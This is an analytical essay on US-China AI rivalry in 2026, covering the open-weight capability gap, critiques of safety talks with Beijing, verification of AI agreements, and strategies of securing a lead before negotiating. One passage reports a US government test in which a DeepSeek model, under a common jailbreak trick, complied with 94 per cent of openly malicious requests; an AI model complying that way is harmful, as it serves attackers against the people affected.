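On 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke in Shanghai, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

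The company released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given it a score of 55. No open-weight model had come so near the top before. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but three other leading American models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach benchmark scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

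Three months is a reasonable estimate for publicly available models, but other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate. However, the analysis predates K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether the difference persists.

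None of these figures includes models that American companies have built but not released. They also measure how long ago American models reached a given level, not how soon China could pull ahead. Some Chinese progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because Chinese companies have also published real innovations. To the extent that they depend on distillation, they can follow American companies closely but can't overtake them.

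Estimates based on computing power give the United States a longer lead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that America had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that Chinese companies have made up for much of that disadvantage, at least on benchmarks. More computing power would still let American companies run more copies of their models and more experiments, which may matter a lot if AI does part of the research.

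### Which claims held up

The claim that China couldn't or wouldn't catch up in capability was wrong. China is still behind, but the gap is now a few months on most measures. Since January 2025, people who supported an American pause because they expected the gap to keep growing have needed a different argument.

The claim that China had no state AGI programme has held up much better. The Commission offered no evidence of one in 2024, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and in 2026 Brookings still described a policy focused on adoption. A secret programme is possible, but one on the scale of Lovely's example would take so many of the country's chips that Chinese AI companies, and probably foreign analysts, would notice. Smaller government efforts would be easier to miss. Chinese leaders' views may also have changed during 2026 as the models improved, so this judgement is less secure for late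 2026 than for the start of the year.

Whether China's leaders seek a decisive strategic advantage is the hardest question because their aims are private. Gao Wen, a scientist who has briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Such language shows that influential people connect AI with national power, but not that they expect one breakthrough to settle the competition, as many American advocates of racing do. China could seek dominance through factories, robots and widely used models without caring much about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" is therefore too strong for the general rivalry, though it may be right for a Chinese plan to win that rivalry with AGI.

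Nobody has tested whether China would refuse to slow down, because the United States has never stopped. In the thread that DMMF started, one person thought that China increasingly saw itself as a "wise elder" trying to restrain a reckless America. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, called its talk of restraint "sour grapes" from a country with nothing significant to deploy. China now has powerful models that it could hold back, but it has shown no interest in doing so. Its regulators did make Baidu wait months for permission to release its ERNIE chatbot to the public in 2023, but they did so to protect political control, and Baidu could keep developing the model while it waited.

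The sour-grapes view therefore seems more plausible than it did in 2023, though Beijing's answer might change if Washington also offered to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to if the race narrative becomes widely accepted. It also points out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

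## The argument that safety engagement with China is naive or self-defeating

National-security critics call working with Beijing on AI safety naive because they expect talks to produce nothing of value. They also call it self-defeating because they think talks do damage, by slowing Western companies, passing knowledge to Chinese ones or making the Chinese government look responsible. Wasting some officials' time is a poor reason to refuse talks, so critics who oppose all contact need the second charge as well. A record of failed talks supports the first charge, but the second requires evidence of actual harm.

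### McGuire's four premises

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the most complete version of the first charge. He led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Before the May 2026 summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

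McGuire's argument has four premises. Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. It won't accept real limits on its AI while it believes it can close the gap, which McGuire put at eight months. It distrusts arms control and would see any limit on its AI as arms control. Finally, an agreement would be "impossible to verify", and China would probably break it.

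McGuire attributes China's distrust of arms control partly to history. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators made no substantive progress on nuclear weapons before that crisis, but signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it.

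These premises are mainly reasons to doubt a binding deal. They don't show that comparing ways to test models would waste officials' time, and McGuire doesn't claim that it would. He accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and thinks a dialogue could help prepare for later negotiations. He would support a dialogue limited to safety if Washington combined it with "maximum pressure" through export controls. In practice he is fairly close to Singer, who also refuses to trade chips for safety promises. McGuire's argument is a much stronger objection to MIRI's proposed halt.

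### Critics who go further or argue differently

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". His argument would apply to any two rivals. If both governments believed in superintelligence enough to fear it, they would also believe that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to break an agreement and rush ahead, and would expect the other to do the same.

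This is awkward for safety advocates who hope that fear will make leaders cooperate. One answer is Tegmark's "suicide race" argument that nobody gains from winning a race to build something uncontrollable. But leaders who think that control is difficult but probably achievable could be badly frightened and still race.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks but opposes agreements. In *AI Dialogue with China*, R Street warns that productive conversations "can drift into binding constraints", which hold back only the side that obeys them.

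The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that specializes in nuclear strategy, contradicts McGuire, who expects China to avoid commitments. NIPP holds that China has a "strong preference" for international arms control on AI because Beijing "intends to cheat". Both could be right if China refuses strict agreements but welcomes vague ones. Without that distinction, a reader who accepted both views would take either a Chinese refusal or a Chinese offer as proof of bad faith.

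Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist in *MAD problem* (2026) that China's stated worries about AI safety were performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad".

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" for Foreign Affairs, share the fear of an AI disaster. But they see chip restrictions as a possible safety measure that doesn't need China's consent. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe summarizes them as arguing that such restrictions may make a disaster less likely. Restrictions could also make companies less careful about safety. The Economist suggests that Chinese laboratories may be lax about safety partly because they lack the time and money for testing, and a company short of chips has less to spare.

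Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who researched the subject at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports talks but criticizes some of their advocates. In a ChinaTalk piece before the September summit, he called plans for a US-China deal that included a pause in AI training by 2029 "wide-eyed". He thought the AI safety community needed better arguments for officials "weathered by years of fractious dialogue".

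Kimmel also polled seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues. They rated the value and feasibility of twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost everything. A poll of thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's contacts, can't show which group is right, but the difference suggests that "naive" is partly a complaint by former negotiators about people who have never negotiated with Beijing.

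### What happened in Geneva

McGuire's main evidence about China's motives is the only round of official AI talks held under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. He writes that the United States sent "leading technical experts" to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in favour of new talks, describes the delegations similarly. The Economist's sources went further and said that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip controls.

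According to the White House (2024), the Chinese delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the main economic planning agency and the internet regulator, as well as the foreign ministry and a Party foreign affairs office. R Street mentions only the foreign ministry. But the list of agencies doesn't show how much the delegates knew about AI, and the Chinese co-chair was the diplomat responsible for North America and Oceania. The American team's two leaders were also policy officials, one from the National Security Council and one from the State Department.

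In a summary translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that China protested about American "restrictions and pressure". It also said that both sides presented their views on AI risks and what they were doing about them, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal to discuss safety, although governments write such summaries to make meetings look orderly. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours and stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported that the Americans also complained, about China's "misuse of AI".

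Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, concedes that the meeting had no significant results. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

People who were in or near government also disagree about why the talks failed. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called them "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. The two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda, which Hass thought officials should settle before they meet. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who visited China in April 2026, wrote for Townhall (2026) that the talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". McGuire attributes the failure to bad faith. A single badly prepared meeting can't show which of them is right,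 because Chinese diplomats would probably have complained about chips in any case.

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that Helen Toner, a Georgetown University analyst and former OpenAI board member, suggested at the time that the real test of the Geneva talks would be whether they continued. By that standard they failed, since Biden's term ended without a second round.

The talks of September 2026 are a better test of whether Beijing joins safety talks only to get technology. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents, the US trade representative said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China still agreed within a week to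 an incident channel and an AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

If China valued talks only as a way to get chips, it should have held out. It may have had other reasons to agree, since the same summit extended a trade truce and China gives up very little by accepting an incident channel. The dialogue may also offer useful knowledge, because Bessent said it would cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Still, China's behaviour in Geneva, as McGuire describes it, did not prevent a deal two years later.

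### The statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Few people would disagree, but Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China is generally suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would also mean taking a different position from its partner Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

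McGuire thinks the statement was sensible but calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other part of its armed forces. He also doubts that it can be a template for agreements that restrict how China develops AI. MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire in their July article for Brookings. They agree that each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, so the statement wasn't a bargain and the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to make it. But they regard this as a good model for future understandings.

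Their reading and McGuire's are compatible. The statement shows that Beijing will join Washington in saying something specific about AI and security if it already agrees, but not that it would accept a limit it disliked. The time the statement took is also discouraging, because frontier models change every few months.

There may now be a second case. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons, but this is Bessent's description, and he didn't define "major". An officer who approves a long list of targets chosen by a machine would arguably meet the requirement. Both armies could keep using AI for almost everything, so McGuire's point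 that they are unwilling to give up its advantages mostly still holds.

### Limits, arms control and the Cold War

McGuire seems right that China won't accept serious limits at present. The Economist reported in May that Chinese diplomats had floated "pausing" AI development. But in September, Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown.

The US government has shown the same attitude, however. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A refusal to accept limits is therefore poor evidence that China in particular is acting in bad faith, but it does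 make a treaty less likely, because neither government is offering one.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment avoid the problem by proposing "AI safety in parallel". As in the dialogue that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, the two countries would exchange information and each would improve its own safeguards. Neither would have to match the other's rules, so there would be no shared commitments to break and little to verify. But this approach can't reassure a government that is afraid to slow down alone.

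Other specialists support McGuire on arms control. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear negotiations at Carnegie, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century also left Chinese officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second place. Kimmel points out that China appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and may treat AI the same way.

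The usual reply is that the Americans and Soviets made agreements without trusting each other. R. David Edelman, who takes part in a seven-year-old unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says it too rests on mutual interest rather than trust. The Cold War precedent is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that hostility rules out every agreement, but it doesn't show that enemies can reach one before a disaster. By McGuire's own account, it took a nuclear crisis to produce the first results. Jeffrey Ding similarly told The Economist that real momentum on industrial safety tends to come only "after a tragic accident", citing Bhopal and Chernobyl.

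The precedents for cyber threats are weaker than the nuclear ones. Supporters of cooperation sometimes cite both, as GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, does in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets through hacking, but Kimmel describes that deal as short-lived and unenforceable. It depended on what each side intended, and neither trusted the other to judge that.

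R Street cites agreements that did damage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan abandoned it in the 1930s, after the other four had spent years designing their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

The second example suits AI better, because hidden cheating is the main worry. But the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, because it saw little military use for them. The treaty therefore required it to give up less than R Street implies. An AI treaty would be more dangerous if it made a country give up something it badly wanted while a rival secretly kept it.

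### Whether anyone could detect cheating

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have no simple measure of what an AI model can do. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities. Sullivan, who favours talks, agrees that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The same model can help a scientist or an attacker, and outsiders cannot see which use a government intends.

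Supporters of a treaty answer that inspectors could check hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few factories and sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare the chips at declared sites with sales records, then monitor how operators use them. The Economist mentions a version in which data centres send information about their activity to an international umpire, much as nuclear plants report to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

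This could make it risky for a government to attempt a very large secret training run. It would work less well against smuggled or undeclared chips, and even less well against research into training methods that need fewer chips. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who presented the institute's treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work and that some verification methods may not be feasible.

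"Impossible" is therefore too strong a description of every agreement, and McGuire doesn't consistently believe it. Later in the same article, he writes that if the United States had a much larger lead, China would probably comply because it "would fear detection and reprisal", and that superior American models would make both possible. If better models could detect cheating, then verification is currently difficult but not impossible.

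The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. An AI agreement on the same principle might cover the largest data centres and leave out research methods, which would be far less than MIRI wants.

### Whether talks have done harm

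The self-defeating charge needs evidence that engagement has made things worse. The critics offer very little.

Some critics claim that safety engagement with China slows the West, but none discussed here names an American model that was delayed, or a law that was passed, because of a dialogue with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Andreessen was arguing against AI safety regulation at home, not against talks with Beijing. A halt to AI development could leave the United States exposed if China cheated, but no government has agreed to one.

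Critics also worry that negotiations delay tougher policies. Kimmel reports their argument that long talks benefit China by preserving the status quo. However, the AI talks did not stop the US Commerce Department from tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. The restrictions included chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

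The risk of leaks is more serious, because knowledge about safety can also make models more useful. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Ding says it is hard to separate the data used to monitor safety from information that matters for development. Even supporters of engagement take this risk seriously, as the title of RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) shows. One solution suggested in *The Economist* is to agree on common tests but keep the results private.

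Plenty of evidence shows that American AI technology reaches China. McGuire lists smuggled chips and distillation. Chinese companies also use code that American ones publish openly, and Baidu, for example, has adopted Anthropic's open-source software for connecting AI agents. None of this depends on safety talks, and McGuire gives no example of a technique that leaked through them. A leak could stay secret, though, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against leaks than it would be against product delays. Some people in China suspect the reverse, that Americans want safety data in order to steal Chinese secrets.

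The legitimacy charge has the best evidence. Before the Geneva talks, Tong Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joined such talks partly to show itself as a "responsible power". Chinese state media also use famous visitors for publicity. Thome notes that Xinhua quoted Eric Schmidt at the 2025 Shanghai conference on the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models. The quote promotes Chinese technology more than China's record on safety.

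It is harder to show that such praise increased Beijing's influence. Thome observes that Schmidt, Hinton and other prominent Western speakers from earlier years were absent in 2026. WAICO still attracted founding members, and those governments presumably cared more about what China offered them than about which Westerners attended. The same worry about prestige motivated objections to inviting China to Bletchley.

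Not engaging could do harm too, though the evidence for this is also mostly hypothetical. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* for regular contact before an emergency. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, officials who had never discussed such incidents would have to work out within hours whether it was an accident. A hotline alone may not be enough, as the balloon crisis showed. Officials who know their counterparts might be more likely to get an answer, but no AI emergency has tested that.

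## The argument for securing a lead before negotiating

McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but he still wants an eventual agreement, after the United States has extended its lead. Some people who take catastrophic risk very seriously also favour securing a lead first. The best known is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025).

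The argument has three steps. First, a country that is well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe without losing first place. Second, a rival that is well behind has more reason to accept limits, especially if they also bind the leader. Third, export controls can create the lead, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips that China can't yet make. Amodei's position is roughly to accept the first step but doubt that China will ever bargain.

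### From Amodei's coalition to "maximum pressure"

Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", set out the plan that *The Hopium Wars* attacks. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. The passage is about getting rivals to stop competing with democracies, and doesn't mention limits on dangerous AI. Corr, who supports the plan, hopes it will stop Chinese aggression against Taiwan and other neighbours and then help bring democracy to China. Those goals give Beijing a strong reason to refuse.

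Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, was again mainly about power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China had the chips too, he thought it might direct more of its talent to military uses and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might be able to use them to build better ones and make a temporary lead last. He didn't think China could smuggle in enough chips, because $10 billion of trade is hard to hide, even if $1 billion can be hidden.

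In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he said that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. He said American opponents of AI regulation were "absolutely correct" that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down. He saw export controls as a way to avoid this problem. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could also stay ahead by accelerating, but that would leave less time to be careful.

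Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile. He was sceptical of cooperation with China, but thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer and were worth having for that. He said that only compelling evidence of a danger to every country would persuade two superpowers to pause. He later described the extra time in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a buffer that democracies could "spend", and added in a footnote that it couldn't last more than a few years because China would build its own chips.

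Anthropic's *2028* (2026) appeared on 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing. The company thought quick action could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It wanted Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off the overseas data centres where Chinese companies use American chips, and punish distillation. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and wrote that such talks have the best prospects when America has a large advantage. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

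Anthropic says little about why a lead would help the talks, but McGuire explains it more fully. He sees three options: loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls. He thinks pressure could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, he argues, it would feel threatened and would welcome a deal that restrained American AI even modestly. It would then keep the deal for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

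In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely more on threats. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, a strike on its data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. Like McGuire, they trust strength more than promises. But a country that is behind can still sabotage the leader, so this kind of deterrence doesn't depend on having a lead.

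### What a lead would buy

In Amodei's example, the United States uses a quarter of its lead for safety. The table applies the same fraction to McGuire's figures and to the roughly three-month gap Raschka measured in December 2026. The last column shows what would happen if American companies instead stopped for six months while Chinese companies continued at the same speed.

| American lead | A quarter of the lead | After a six-month pause |
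|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months ahead |
| 18 months | 4½ months | 12 months ahead |
| 8 months | 2 months | 2 months ahead |
| 3 months | about 3 weeks | 3 months behind |

The last column may be too gloomy, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models and might slow down if those stopped improving.

Amodei doesn't say what anyone would achieve in six months. Two months might be enough to test a finished model thoroughly, but probably not to invent a new way of controlling it. Tegmark wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for AGI that people can control. If control takes decades to achieve, a 24-month lead is hardly more useful than a three-month one. The plan makes most sense to people who think careful engineers could make advanced AI safe within a couple of years.

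A lead also provides leverage, and its length matters more here. McGuire says AI models are doubling in capability every four months. Taken literally, that means a three-month lead gives America an advantage of about 1.7 times, an eight-month lead fourfold, and a 24-month lead 64-fold. Capability isn't really a single quantity, but the arithmetic shows why McGuire thinks China would bargain differently at 24 months.

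However, each month the United States pauses to work on safety shrinks the lead that is supposed to make Beijing negotiate. With a 24-month lead, it could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead when it negotiates. If it started only eight months ahead, the same pause would leave it with a two-month lead and use up most of its leverage.

A three-month lead is too small to be of much use, so the argument becomes a case for building a larger one, which takes time. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the gap would take 15 months to grow from three months to 18. If Chinese developers kept going at half the American speed, it would take 30 months. For America to be 12 months ahead by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would have to advance at about five-eighths of the American speed from December 2026 onwards. For a 24-month lead, they would have to advance at about an eighth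 of the American speed. Some measures show a wider gap, so the current lead may be larger than three months. But Amodei expects the critical period to come within a few years, and a lead gained after it would not help.

Supporters can reply that a narrow gap makes tighter controls more urgent, which follows if the controls work. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Anthropic replies that companies need computing power to discover efficient methods, so the country with more chips should discover more of them. Jeffrey Ding is unconvinced and, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs.

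Anthropic answered this objection, but its explanation is hard to test. Anthropic credits the controls when Chinese companies fall behind, and points to loopholes and Chinese talent when they keep up. Both explanations could be true. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad should provide a better test, if Washington enforces them.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

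Tegmark has described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", which he doubts anyone can do. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the phrase "scaling quickly" in Amodei's 2024 plan "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. He expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners.

Anthropic's own scenarios give some support to this worry. In the one it hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". A country that used its lead to slow down for safety would normally see the lead shrink. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but it doesn't describe any American company slowing down.

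Amodei answers that a law could make companies slow down. Two American companies may not trust each other to be careful, but one law can bind both, and a comfortable lead over China would remove the main argument against passing it. He proposed such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

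This would be a real way to use part of a lead, though a company whose release is blocked could still train its next model or use the current one internally. It also requires politicians who want to do it. Amodei conceded in *The Adolescence of Technology* that American policymakers had largely rejected even his modest proposals because there was so much money to be made from AI. He called this "the trap". If American companies won't give up that money while China is close behind, they may not give it up once they are safely ahead.

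Tegmark proposes that each government set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as it does for medicines, without waiting for the others. The standards would allow "tool AI" that people can control but hold back AGI until its developers could prove it safe. The United States and China could harmonize their rules later and press other countries to follow. Neither would need a lead for this, but each would have to believe that uncontrolled AGI was useless to its rival as well. Amodei thinks AGI can be controlled, so in his view an American ban would leave it to China.

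One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the two men also fear different outcomes. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is more likely than loss of control would want democracies to have a lead even if they used none of the extra time for safety. In Tegmark's view, such a lead only determines which country loses control first.

### Whether pressure makes Beijing more willing

McGuire's remedy doesn't fit well with his own account of Chinese thinking. If Chinese strategists distrust arms control as deeply as he says, they might respond to falling further behind by refusing to sign anything until they had caught up. China appears to have taken that approach to nuclear weapons.

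Pressure may also convince Beijing that safety talk is a form of containment. China already complains about foreign restrictions on supplies in its own texts on AI governance. Amodei wants China to take AI safety seriously, but he also wants a coalition to deny it chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the two as one policy.

Supporters of pressure answer that issues can be handled separately. McGuire would tell Beijing from the start that a dialogue covers only safety. Amodei has said that he doesn't want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Supporters also argue that concessions might not build trust. When Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chips, China limited imports of them.

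The agreements of autumn 2026 give some support to negotiating on AI separately from export controls, which evidently don't rule out small agreements. China accepted an incident channel and, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, an understanding on military AI, even though Washington kept its chip controls and then tightened them.

But this doesn't show that falling behind makes China more cooperative. At the time of the failed Geneva talks in May 2024, China was about seven months from matching OpenAI's newest model. It agreed to more in late 2026, when the gap was smaller on most measures. The 2026 agreements required little of either side, and no one has tested whether a much weaker China would accept real limits. Still, if weakness were the main reason China cooperated, it should have agreed to more in 2024 than in 2026.

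Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group and Huawei's Eric Xu have both suggested that Chinese concern about AI risk may grow as China's AI becomes more capable. If they are right, controls that keep China behind could also delay the concern that supporters of talks are counting on.

Controls could make Chinese models less safe in the meantime if companies that are short of chips skimp on testing. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test doesn't show that a chip shortage was the cause, and a company with more chips might use them to train a bigger model rather than to do more testing.

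One compromise would be to rent computing power to Chinese laboratories only for safety tests. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a provider can cut off rented chips instantly, which it can't do with chips it has sold. The provider would still have to check that the customer was running only safety tests.

### Whether a close race favours caution

Amodei thinks a close race makes restraint impossible. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue the reverse in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

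If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and a truce leaves both sides where they are, racing beats a truce only for a side with more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. Both sides should therefore prefer a truce at even odds, but a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning should race, however much the other side wants to stop.

A gap wide enough to make China want a deal could also make the United States lose interest in one, which is a problem for the plan to secure a lead first. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this problem gets worse if AI helps to build better AI, because each extra step ahead is then worth more than the last, and the leading country has good reason to try harder.

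Fear of catastrophe could persuade the leading country to accept a truce. If, in the same example, racing also carried a one-in-five chance of an AI disaster as bad as losing, even a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning would do slightly better with a truce. Amodei and McGuire's argument therefore depends on American leaders still fearing their own technology after they have pulled ahead.

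Amodei and the two lawyers are partly answering different questions. Amodei asks what each country will do on its own, and neither can safely stop alone when the other is close behind. The lawyers ask what the countries should do if an agreement is available, and propose a jointly run AI laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each country would worry that the other was racing in secret, and the lawyers' only model for checking is the inspections under the New START nuclear treaty, which they concede have broken down. A close race may well make both governments want a truce, but it also makes cheating more dangerous, because a few months of hidden work could decide the outcome.

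The prospect of a wide lead could also provoke conflict. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country expecting its rival to leap ahead might start a war while it still had a chance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage in much the same situation. Amodei hoped in January 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable. If Beijing came to believe this was about to happen, it might attack American data centres before asking for talks.

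## Whether the China AI Safety and Development Association is a counterpart to Western safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute (AISI). Since February 2025, it has been the obvious contact for anyone who wants to compare safety tests with China.

AISIs vary, but the British and American ones, which came first, have four main jobs. They test frontier models, for instance to see whether a model would help a novice launch a cyberattack. They also research testing and other safeguards, advise their governments, and deal with similar bodies abroad. In their June 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA existed mainly to deal with bodies abroad. Its member institutions do much that the association doesn't, so the table lists them separately.

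| Job | British and American AISIs | CnAISDA itself | Its members and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes, with developers' cooperation | No known tests | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and others run tests |
| Research | Yes | No research teams of its own | Yes, at several universities and laboratories |
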